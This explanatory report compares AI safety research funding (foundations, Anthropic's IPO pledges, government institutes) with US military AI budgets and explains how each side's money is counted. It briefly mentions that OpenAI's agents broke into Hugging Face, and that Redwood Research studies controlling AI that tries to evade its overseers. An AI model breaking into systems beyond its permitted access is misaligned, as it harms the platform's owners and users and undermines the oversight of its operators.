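# AI Safety Research Funding Compared with Military and Intelligence AI Budgets

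## What is being compared, and how the money is counted

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and develop AI for uses ranging from office software to weapons. People who worry about AI often compare spending on the two, and the ratios they publish range between a few to one and thousands to one.

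Two figures from 2026 show the scale of the funding and the difficulty of comparing it. Coefficient Giving, a large US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety during the year (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). In November, the government technology publication MeriTalk reported that the US Department of Defense (DOD) had asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure alone. Neither figure measures spending, since some of the grantmaker's largest grants run for two or three years and Congress has not provided the $46 billion. A fair comparison needs to define what counts on each side and count the money at the same stage.

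### AI safety research in the narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, AI safety research is research meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Its main branches are alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (examining a model's internal computations to work out how it turns inputs into outputs) and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The broad sense also includes reliability, security, the prevention of misuse, policy research and the training of new researchers.

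Some funders write narrow definitions into their terms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, and on which work would make such a catastrophe less likely. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme with a similar focus, the Alignment Project. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects must either prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them, or design systems that do not attempt them.

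The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University needed a definition of AI safety research that would let it count papers, and it deliberately chose a broad one. It includes research on making AI systems do their intended job, with minimal adverse side effects, under real-world conditions. Staff labelled articles by hand using this definition, and ETO then trained a classifier to label the rest of the English-language AI literature. ETO warns that its numbers are estimates and that someone with a more specific idea of safety may have different research in mind.

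Philosophers have argued over which boundary is better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, contrast a "Safety Conception", under which any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, with a "Catastrophic Conception", under which the field deals mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They defend the Safety Conception, which is wider than the broad sense because it includes bias, privacy and economic harm. Their practical argument is that the boundary affects whose views are heard and which research gets priority, so a narrow one can lead to the neglect of useful work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reaches a similar position from a review of peer-reviewed papers, which found that researchers had far more varied motives than existential risk. That sample is skewed, though, because much narrow-sense work appears in preprints, technical reports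 and forum posts.

Which definition of AI safety to use depends on the question. Audits of credit-scoring software should count for someone interested in all harm from AI, but not for someone who wants to know how well the world is preparing for an AI catastrophe. Changing the definition partway through ruins a comparison, for instance by setting a narrow safety total against a military total that includes every system with a computer in it.

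### Five hard cases

Training a chatbot to follow instructions is probably the hardest work to classify as safety or commercial spending, because it makes a product both safer and easier to sell. Usually, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list this among the techniques for reducing harm. ETO counts alignment with human intentions as safety research but excludes general gains in accuracy, and instruction training improves both.

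*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capability. It combined each of 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number for general capability, then checked how closely various safety tests followed that number. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability, higher than the 67.5% average for the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model and present the result as safety progress, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. The models are now old, and the correlation does not prove that instruction training has no safety value, but it does mean that a budget line for such training cannot go into a safety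 total just because it is labelled as safety. It makes sense to count ordinary instruction training as product development, and to count research on supervising models that outperform their supervisors towards the narrow total.

In red-teaming before a product launch, testers pose as malicious users and try to make the model misbehave. Looking for instructions for making a chemical weapon fits the narrow sense of AI safety, while looking for hate speech or leaks of private data fits only the broad one. Red-teaming also may not be research. A company that runs the same set of attacks before every release is doing quality control, and can report a large safety budget without learning anything new.

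Securing model weights means preventing theft of the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without any safeguards its developer runs around it. The broad sense of AI safety covers this work, and Coefficient Giving groups security with technical safety in its totals. ETO's definition fits it poorly, because theft of a model is not really a side effect of deploying it. Companies would also protect their weights as trade secrets even if they gave no thought to safety, so only part of the cost is safety spending, and outsiders can't tell which part.

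Policy work includes both research and advocacy, and a think tank may well use one grant for both. Policy research, such as a study of a licensing scheme for the largest models, counts as safety research in the broad sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include it, but ETO mostly leaves it out, reasoning that it shapes other people's incentives instead of dealing directly with AI systems. Advocacy, such as lobbying for a bill, is not research in either sense, even when its purpose is safety.

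The last case could be counted on either side of the comparison. A defence laboratory trains an image classifier to recognise tanks through smoke, snow and camouflage. ETO lists robustness to noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs as a safety topic, so the project could qualify under its rules, but not as safety research in the narrow sense. Defence officials would usually call it AI assurance, which means testing and evidence that a system does what its user needs under the conditions of use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test depends on the project's aim, which is mixed here because a better classifier would lead to fewer strikes on ambulances and more on tanks. Anyone who counts the project as safety research has to subtract its funding from the military total to avoid counting it twice.

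### What makes a budget item "military AI"

It is also hard to decide what counts as military AI spending, and the official definition helps little. DOD's 2018 AI strategy, quoted in the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence.

When DOD buys a language model to draft memos for staff officers, the military is clearly paying for AI, but the product may be the same one an insurance company uses. The spending can also be hard to find in the accounts. DOD often pays for day-to-day services with operations-and-maintenance money, and according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), the department's inventory of AI projects left that money out because DOD could not track it in enough detail.

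A drone with an autopilot arguably counts as AI, since flying normally takes human intelligence, but most of its price may go on the airframe, the motor and the warhead. *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, from GovWin, a market-research service for government contractors, put the FY2025 request at $20.9 billion by counting the full amount for every programme that used AI in part. Counting only the software would give a lower figure, perhaps much lower.

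A data centre is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. The same servers can train a targeting model, run payroll or host a safety test, but the budget lists only the building and chips the department wanted, not what they are used for.

GAO found that DOD's inventory also excluded classified activities. The defence bill's public totals do include money for secret intelligence programmes, but only a classified annex breaks it down, so outsiders cannot see how much of it pays for AI.

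### One defence dollar, from request to payment

The US government's fiscal year (FY) starts in October, so FY2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027.

The money is first counted in the administration's budget request to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the FY2027 defence request at $1.45 trillion. The White House sent an outline on April 3, 2026, and DOD sent the line-by-line detail on April 21.

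The next step is authorization, in which the armed services committees of the House and Senate write an annual defence act that permits programmes and sets amounts for them. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* notes that the act does not itself provide funding, though it gives a fair idea of what Congress thinks.

The money comes with an appropriation, a separate law from separate committees. The Constitution allows no payment from the Treasury without one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). Appropriations can differ from requests and often arrive late. For FY2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), Congress provided $839.2 billion in the main defence bill, $8.4 billion more than DOD had requested under that bill, but only on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal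 year. For part of that time, a stopgap law held DOD roughly to the previous year's funding levels and barred new research programmes, so a new AI project in the request could not start with FY2026 money while it applied.

Next, when the Army signs a contract for the drone software, it creates an obligation, a legal duty to pay. DOD may take years to obligate its money. It entered FY2026 with $382.4 billion that Congress had already provided but DOD had not yet obligated. DOD can also shift some money to other purposes through reprogramming, which the Congressional Research Service's *A Defense Budget Primer* (1998) describes. The outlay comes last, when the Treasury pays the contractor. A contract signed in 2027 might lead to payments in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

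Congress can also fund defence through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills that limits debate in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) explains that this limit means supporters do not need the three-fifths vote normally required to end debate. A party with a simple majority can therefore pass the bill alone. The armed services committees write the defence text. The money counts as "mandatory" because it comes from a law other than an appropriations act, while money in regular appropriations acts is "discretionary".

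Congress used this route in July 2025 to provide $156.2 billion for defence as FY2025 money that DOD could obligate through FY2029. DOD nonetheless listed $113.3 billion of it as a "request" in its FY2026 budget, although Congress had already passed the law when the department's budget overview appeared. Adding the money Congress provided for FY2025 to the money DOD requested for FY2026 therefore counts that $113.3 billion twice. The law also came without the usual explanatory statement linking each provision to a line in the budget, which makes the AI share harder to trace.

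For FY2027 the administration again wanted to use reconciliation, this time for $350 billion, including the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. The Republicans then lost Congress in the November elections. Later that month Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the regular bill, and on December 5 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said reconciliation was no longer the path for next year, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The White House still wants the full sum and is looking for other ways to get it. A stopgap funds the government at largely FY2026 levels until December 11, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and one senior Democrat expects an extension into March. Any FY2027 defence figure is therefore still only a request.

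### One philanthropic dollar, from pledge to payment

Foundation money passes through fewer stages, and no law defines them. It starts as a pledge, an announcement that the donor intends to give a certain sum to a certain cause. In an example from outside AI, GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, announced that Coefficient Giving was "committing to set aside" $175 million for its recommendations in 2026. Although the announcement said "committing", this was a pledge in the sense used here, because GiveWell had yet to recommend the opportunities the money was for. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Coefficient Giving later raised the figure to $1 billion as a one-off surge. Pledges can rise a lot within a year, and presumably they can fall too.

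A commitment is firmer, because the foundation has approved a particular grant to a particular recipient. Coefficient Giving reports its AI safety totals as commitments. Its recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. After committing the money, a foundation often pays it in yearly instalments, and the recipient still has to hire people and rent computers before it can do the research.

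In government accounting, the closest match for a commitment is an obligation, and the match for a payment is an outlay. A budget request has no good counterpart, because a foundation that announces a pledge already controls the money, while a department making a request has to ask someone else for it.

An invented example shows what happens when the stages get mixed. A foundation approves a $30 million grant in 2026 and pays it in three equal parts. A defence AI office spends $100 million every year.

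| Year | Defence office | Grant, by year of approval | Grant, by year of payment | Ratio using approvals | Ratio using payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $100m | $30m | $10m | 3.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2027 | $100m | $0 | $10m | no ratio | 10 to 1 |
| 2028 | $100m | $0 | $10m | no ratio | 10 to 1 |
| All three | $300m | $30m | $30m | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Comparing the grant with the office's 2026 budget shows defence outspending safety by about three to one. The same comparison for 2027 shows no safety spending, even though neither the laboratory's work nor the office's changed in size between the two years.

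The error shrinks when many grants overlap, but it does not disappear while a field is growing fast. If the foundation triples its approvals each year, to $90 million in 2027 and $270 million in 2028, always in three-year grants, it pays out $130 million in 2028, less than half of what it announces that year.

Defence figures can contain the same distortion. Vought told a House committee in April 2026 that the planned weapons build-up required multi-year purchase agreements and that "That cost has to be booked in this first year," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's budget director defends White House plan for massive boost* (2026). If the invented office signed a three-year, $300 million contract and booked it all in 2026, its figure for that year would be thirty times the laboratory's $10 million of payments. The comparison is therefore skewed toward whichever side books several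 years at once, and a single year's figures may contain this error on both sides.

### Two senses of "funding gap"

In one sense, a funding gap is the difference or the ratio between two totals. If the world spent $1 billion on AI safety and $50 billion on military AI, the gap would be $49 billion, or fifty to one. This is a matter of counting, and two people who agree on definitions and stages should get the same answer. In the other sense, a funding gap is a shortfall: the distance between what a field receives and what it ought to receive. That requires a target, and a target requires a view about how large the danger is and how much research would reduce it. (Budget officials have a third use. To them a funding gap is a stretch of time in which a department has no appropriation, such as the 42 days at the start of FY2026.)

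Military AI spending can far exceed AI safety spending without AI safety being short of money. If $1 billion were the right amount for AI safety, the shortfall would be zero and the ratio would still be fifty to one. If the right amount were $5 billion, the shortfall would be $4 billion, and halving the military budget would halve the ratio but leave the shortfall unchanged, unless the military programmes were themselves part of the danger. Showing a shortfall therefore requires a further argument about what more money could buy. Part of that argument concerns absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money a field can spend well given its people, organisations and ideas. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and says that its own lack of staff is the main limit on its plans.

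## What foundations and private donors give to AI safety

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. The centre is part of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where the evidence suggests a donation will do the most good. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement alone spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put 2019 spending on reducing risk from AI at between $10 million and $50 million. Compared with the 2017 estimate, Ord's range implies anything from slight growth to a more than fivefold increase.

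Later estimates use the lists of grants that the main funders publish. Analysts pick out the grants for AI safety, add them up by year and subtract money that one fund passed to another. For 2023, this method gives about $46 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals. The total is roughly $80 million, nearly all of it for AI safety in the narrow sense.

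The method leaves out smaller funds, most individual donors, university research grants and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, so its totals are probably too low. It also counts multi-year grants in the year they were approved, so an $11 million, five-year grant to a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, is counted entirely in 2021. Counting gifts to grantmaking organisations when they arrive would also distort the annual totals. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety from 2017 to 2024. Including that gift in the 2021 total would make the year look like the best-funded the field had ever had, though most of the money had yet to reach any researcher.

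### Coefficient Giving's growth

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025 and over four times what the three funds above gave in 2023. It expected its 2026 total to pass $1 billion.

These totals cover technical AI safety, security and field-building, which includes training researchers and helping new organisations start, so they fit the broad sense of AI safety research. Biosecurity has a separate budget of more than $150 million so far in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the closest figures for the narrow sense, reporting technical safety team grants of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. These grants made up a little over a quarter of the AI total in 2024 and a little under half in 2025.

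Coefficient Giving split its 2025 technical funding among more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each. It has since made much larger ones. Of all the grants above $20 million that its catastrophic risk teams, which cover AI and biosecurity, have ever made, most were made in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI system under control even if it is trying to get around its overseers, will receive more than $70 million. Epoch AI's $68 million grant is more than double what it received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years. The three grants total about $300 million, nearly a third of the expected 2026 total if all of them count towards that year.

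Approval has become quicker too. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The funder took 12 days from its first conversation with the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute he founded, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

In March 2026 Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the funder's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. Within six months the funder was on course to triple its AI giving. It says it is hurrying mainly because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to hire before an expected wave of new donations reaches them.

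### Adding up the funders of 2026

Other funders are also growing. The table below adds up funding from the main ones, using public grant lists and announcements, and estimates from mid-2026 where those are unavailable.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | The funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | First half of the year, doubled |
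| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate, from $130m announced by mid-year |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of a planned $20–40m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | Estimate for a new fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate, no total published |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | not published | $10m | $30m raised over three years |
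| Manifund | $6m | $6m | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4m | Plan to multiply $400,000 by ten |
| Long-Term Future Fund | not published | $3m | Estimate, no recent report |
| **Total** | **$541m** | **$1,793m** | |

If the two funds without a 2025 figure gave about as much that year as they are expected to give in 2026, the 2025 total was roughly $0.55 billion. The 2026 total is about $1.8 billion, more than three times as much.

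The funders have different roles and priorities. Longview mainly advises wealthy people on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, supports safety through an "AI resilience" programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is interested in misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems and whether AI systems could have welfare. Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research. Manifund runs a public website where individual grantmakers can fund a project within days.

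The table counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which trains newcomers to the field and has begun making its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons gets its starting money from Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who is also Coefficient Giving's main donor. These overlaps matter little, because removing all five of the smaller funds mentioned here would take only $43 million off the 2026 total.

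The 2026 total depends partly on guesses about Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which together account for $600 million, a third of it. Longview's figure assumes that the second half of the year matches the first, when the sum on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million. If Longview gave nothing more after June and the OpenAI Foundation stopped at $130 million, the total would be about $1.5 billion. Some of the OpenAI Foundation's money also goes to work other than safety research. For 2025, the $400 million listed for Coefficient Giving is the sum of public grants from two of its funds. Using its own figure of $351 million would lower that year's total to about $490 million. The table also combines multi-year commitments with money that recipients already have, so researchers will spend less than $1.8 billion in 2026.

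Estimates of AI safety funding leave out most giving on AI and society. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. If safety means all work against harm from AI, much of the programme's average of $100 million a year would count, but under the narrow definition almost none would.

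### The wealth from Anthropic's listing

The stock market listing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may lead to far larger donations. The company sold shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised to give away a large part of that wealth.

The company's own contribution is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds nearly 850 million shares, or 5% of the total. The seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for those whose offer letters came on or after May 17, 2024.

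UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites an estimate by the technology publication TechCrunch that, at about $95 a share, the fund was worth $80 billion, the employees' pledges $23 billion and the company's match $53 billion. The $156 billion total excludes the founders. The following figures value everything at the offer price and assume that no founder's shares are also in the employee programme.

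| Part | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Shares set aside, but the company controls them |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112bn | A promise about shares they still own |
| Employees' pledges | $20bn | Employees still have to make the gifts |
| Company match | $46bn | The company owes it once employees give |
| **Total** | **$248bn** | |

Anthropic's match is the most certain part of this funding, because the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations under pledges that employees made before September 30 and has already paid some of what it owes. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports from the prospectus that the company recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees gave in August, and settled it in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. The employees' own gifts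 that month were worth between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion, depending on how many of the donors qualified for the three-to-one match.

The Public Benefit Fund is less firm than it looks because its shares remain within Anthropic, which wholly owns the fund as a limited liability company. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that a nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns, while the fund does not have to do either. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities and will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund's stake may grow by two percentage points each time the company's valuation passes certain milestones, the first at about $124.50 a share.

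Most of the shares cannot be turned into grants yet. Employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. For later sales, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. KSL reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so they must wait until November 2027.

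By then the shares could be worth much more or much less. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, a third of what the pledge was worth at the listing. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund by about $850 million, more than all the funders in the table combined gave in 2025.

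A gift of shares can also take a long time to reach a laboratory. Some employees give through donor-advised funds, which hold a donor's charitable money until the donor recommends where it should go. After the employee has given the money and the company has matched it, years may pass before a charity receives any of it.

Very little of this wealth is earmarked for safety research. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research will continue inside the company, and the fund will make other kinds of giving possible (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The only sum the company has named in connection with the fund is $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work. When it announced the fund in October, it gave few details about which organizations or issues the money would support, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies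 are sketching plans*. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will favor AI safety and groups close to effective altruism, but effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare.

Still, a small share could transform the field. One percent of $248 billion is about $2.5 billion, more than every funder in the table expects to give in 2026. Spread over ten years, it would add about $250 million a year, roughly the amount listed for the OpenAI Foundation. These figures don't show whether the field could use that much money well.

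Nobody has a good forecast of how much donors will give in total. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and that spending a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" what the future would bring. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said in an Associated Press story carried by KSL that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

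### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for about three quarters of the table's 2025 total and more than half of its 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes, of which other donors supplied a little over $200 million.

The field has suddenly lost a big donor before. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund, funded by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, granted about $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money. Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. A fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink future gifts, but it would not oblige charities to return earlier ones, because Anthropic's wealth comes from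 a business with real revenue.

A fall in AI companies' valuations would also hurt the organisations that check those companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies that build it. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.

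Critics worry about the donors' influence as well as their solvency. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy at Anthropic and co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, has said Anthropic employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported the remark and a prediction that donors from the industry will avoid groups that want to stop or slow AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs one such group, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing the group money.

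METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models, including Anthropic's. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends on Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, because the stake helps fund the foundations that support METR, and that its reviews of the company are suspiciously favourable. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claims without checking them. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 they moved the shares, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit. Moskovitz replied that he and Tuna do not benefit personally from the shares, and Berger replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. METR says it has never taken payment for assessments that name a company, though AI companies let it use their models for free.

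These replies address personal profit better than institutional interest. If a foundation holds Anthropic shares, a damaging review could reduce what it has to give away, even if nobody gains personally. That is a reason to look closely at the reviews, but Bass would need evidence from them to show that the money had changed them. Elmore's accusation is even harder to test, because a funder that thought a campaign to pause AI was a bad idea would reject it whether or not it cared about Anthropic's share price.

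Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He defended philanthropy's role by arguing that governments move too slowly to build this kind of expertise in time, that companies should not regulate themselves, and that regulators may later hire the people whom donors pay now. Berger said in July that there was plenty of room for other funders and that Coefficient Giving did not expect to be overwhelmingly dominant.

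More donors would make the field less vulnerable to one couple changing their minds. They would do less to make it independent of AI companies, since many of the new donors will be Anthropic employees who hold Anthropic shares. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem, because it owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board. A reviewer funded by both Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation would depend less on either, but would still lose much of its income if AI shares fell.

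## What governments and AI companies spend on AI safety

Government funding could make the field less dependent on AI companies' share prices, because it does not rise and fall with them, but there is not much of it yet. The public institutes that test and study advanced AI in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Canada and Singapore together cost roughly $115 million to $135 million a year, about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026. AI companies may well spend more than governments, but they publish no audited totals, and any estimate depends heavily on assumptions.

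### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has the largest of these budgets. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), plans to spend £66 million on it in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the four years after that (DSIT, 2025). DSIT says the money is meant to maintain current operations, so inflation would slowly reduce what the institute could do with it. DSIT also warns that its plans are only a guide, because it moves money between years and programmes.

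In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period. If the government spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute's budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it starts a year earlier and spreads the money over four years, the figure will be £90 million. Counting the whole £120 million in one year would make the institute's annual budget appear to triple.

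The same package contains larger sums that are easy to mistake for AI safety funding. It gives £165 million to a biosecurity initiative, most of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory may well make the world safer, but it mainly addresses biological threats rather than risks from AI. The credits also differ from cash because a company can value them at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what it costs to run the models.

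DSIT gives one figure for everything the institute does, so it is hard to tell how much of the budget pays for research. The institute's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Alignment Project, the institute's international grant programme, had about £27 million by February 2026, some of it from other funders. Even if the institute had paid for both programmes alone and in a single year, these grants to outsiders would have used less than half of its 2025/26 budget. Most of the money therefore goes on the institute's own staff, computing and running costs. Some of those staff do research in the narrow sense, such as inventing a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but running the same test on each new model is closer to inspection.

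### The American centre

The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. It received $10 million in FY2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but nearly all the budget documents use the older name.

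*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress to the appropriations committees, puts the FY2026 appropriation for all of NIST's AI research and measurement at $55 million, including CAISI's $10 million. The $55 million may suit a broad count of safety research, although it probably includes measurement work with little connection to safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, puts CAISI's FY2026 funding at about $15 million. That figure includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

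*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration's FY2027 request would increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. Congress has not yet passed the appropriation. Not all of the money would go to safety research, because the request includes studies of Chinese models and efforts to spread American AI abroad as well as tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

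A House bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would authorize $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much it would need.

IFP estimated what CAISI would cost if it could do all the work assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. It estimated the staff needed for each task after talking to people at organisations that test AI, and allowed about $350,000 a year per technical employee for pay and overheads. It added 10% of the staffing bill for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. The total came to $84 million a year, or $26 million for a limited version. On these assumptions, about 85% of the larger budget would go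 to staff and their overheads, $7 million to contracts and grants, and a little under $6 million to computing. At the same cost per head, CAISI's present $15 million would pay for 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

Besides its funding problem, CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, carried in La Nación. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre still tests models, so it may be as useful to officials as before, but outside researchers get less from the same $10 million.

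### The European Union and the smaller institutes

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, and only some of its staff work on the dangers of advanced models. When the office had just over 125 staff, its AI safety unit had attracted some top researchers but still lacked a head, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission has since told the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower count for the unit in July.

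The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* repeats a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These officials mainly check whether companies obey the law, which requires technical skill but is not research in the usual sense.

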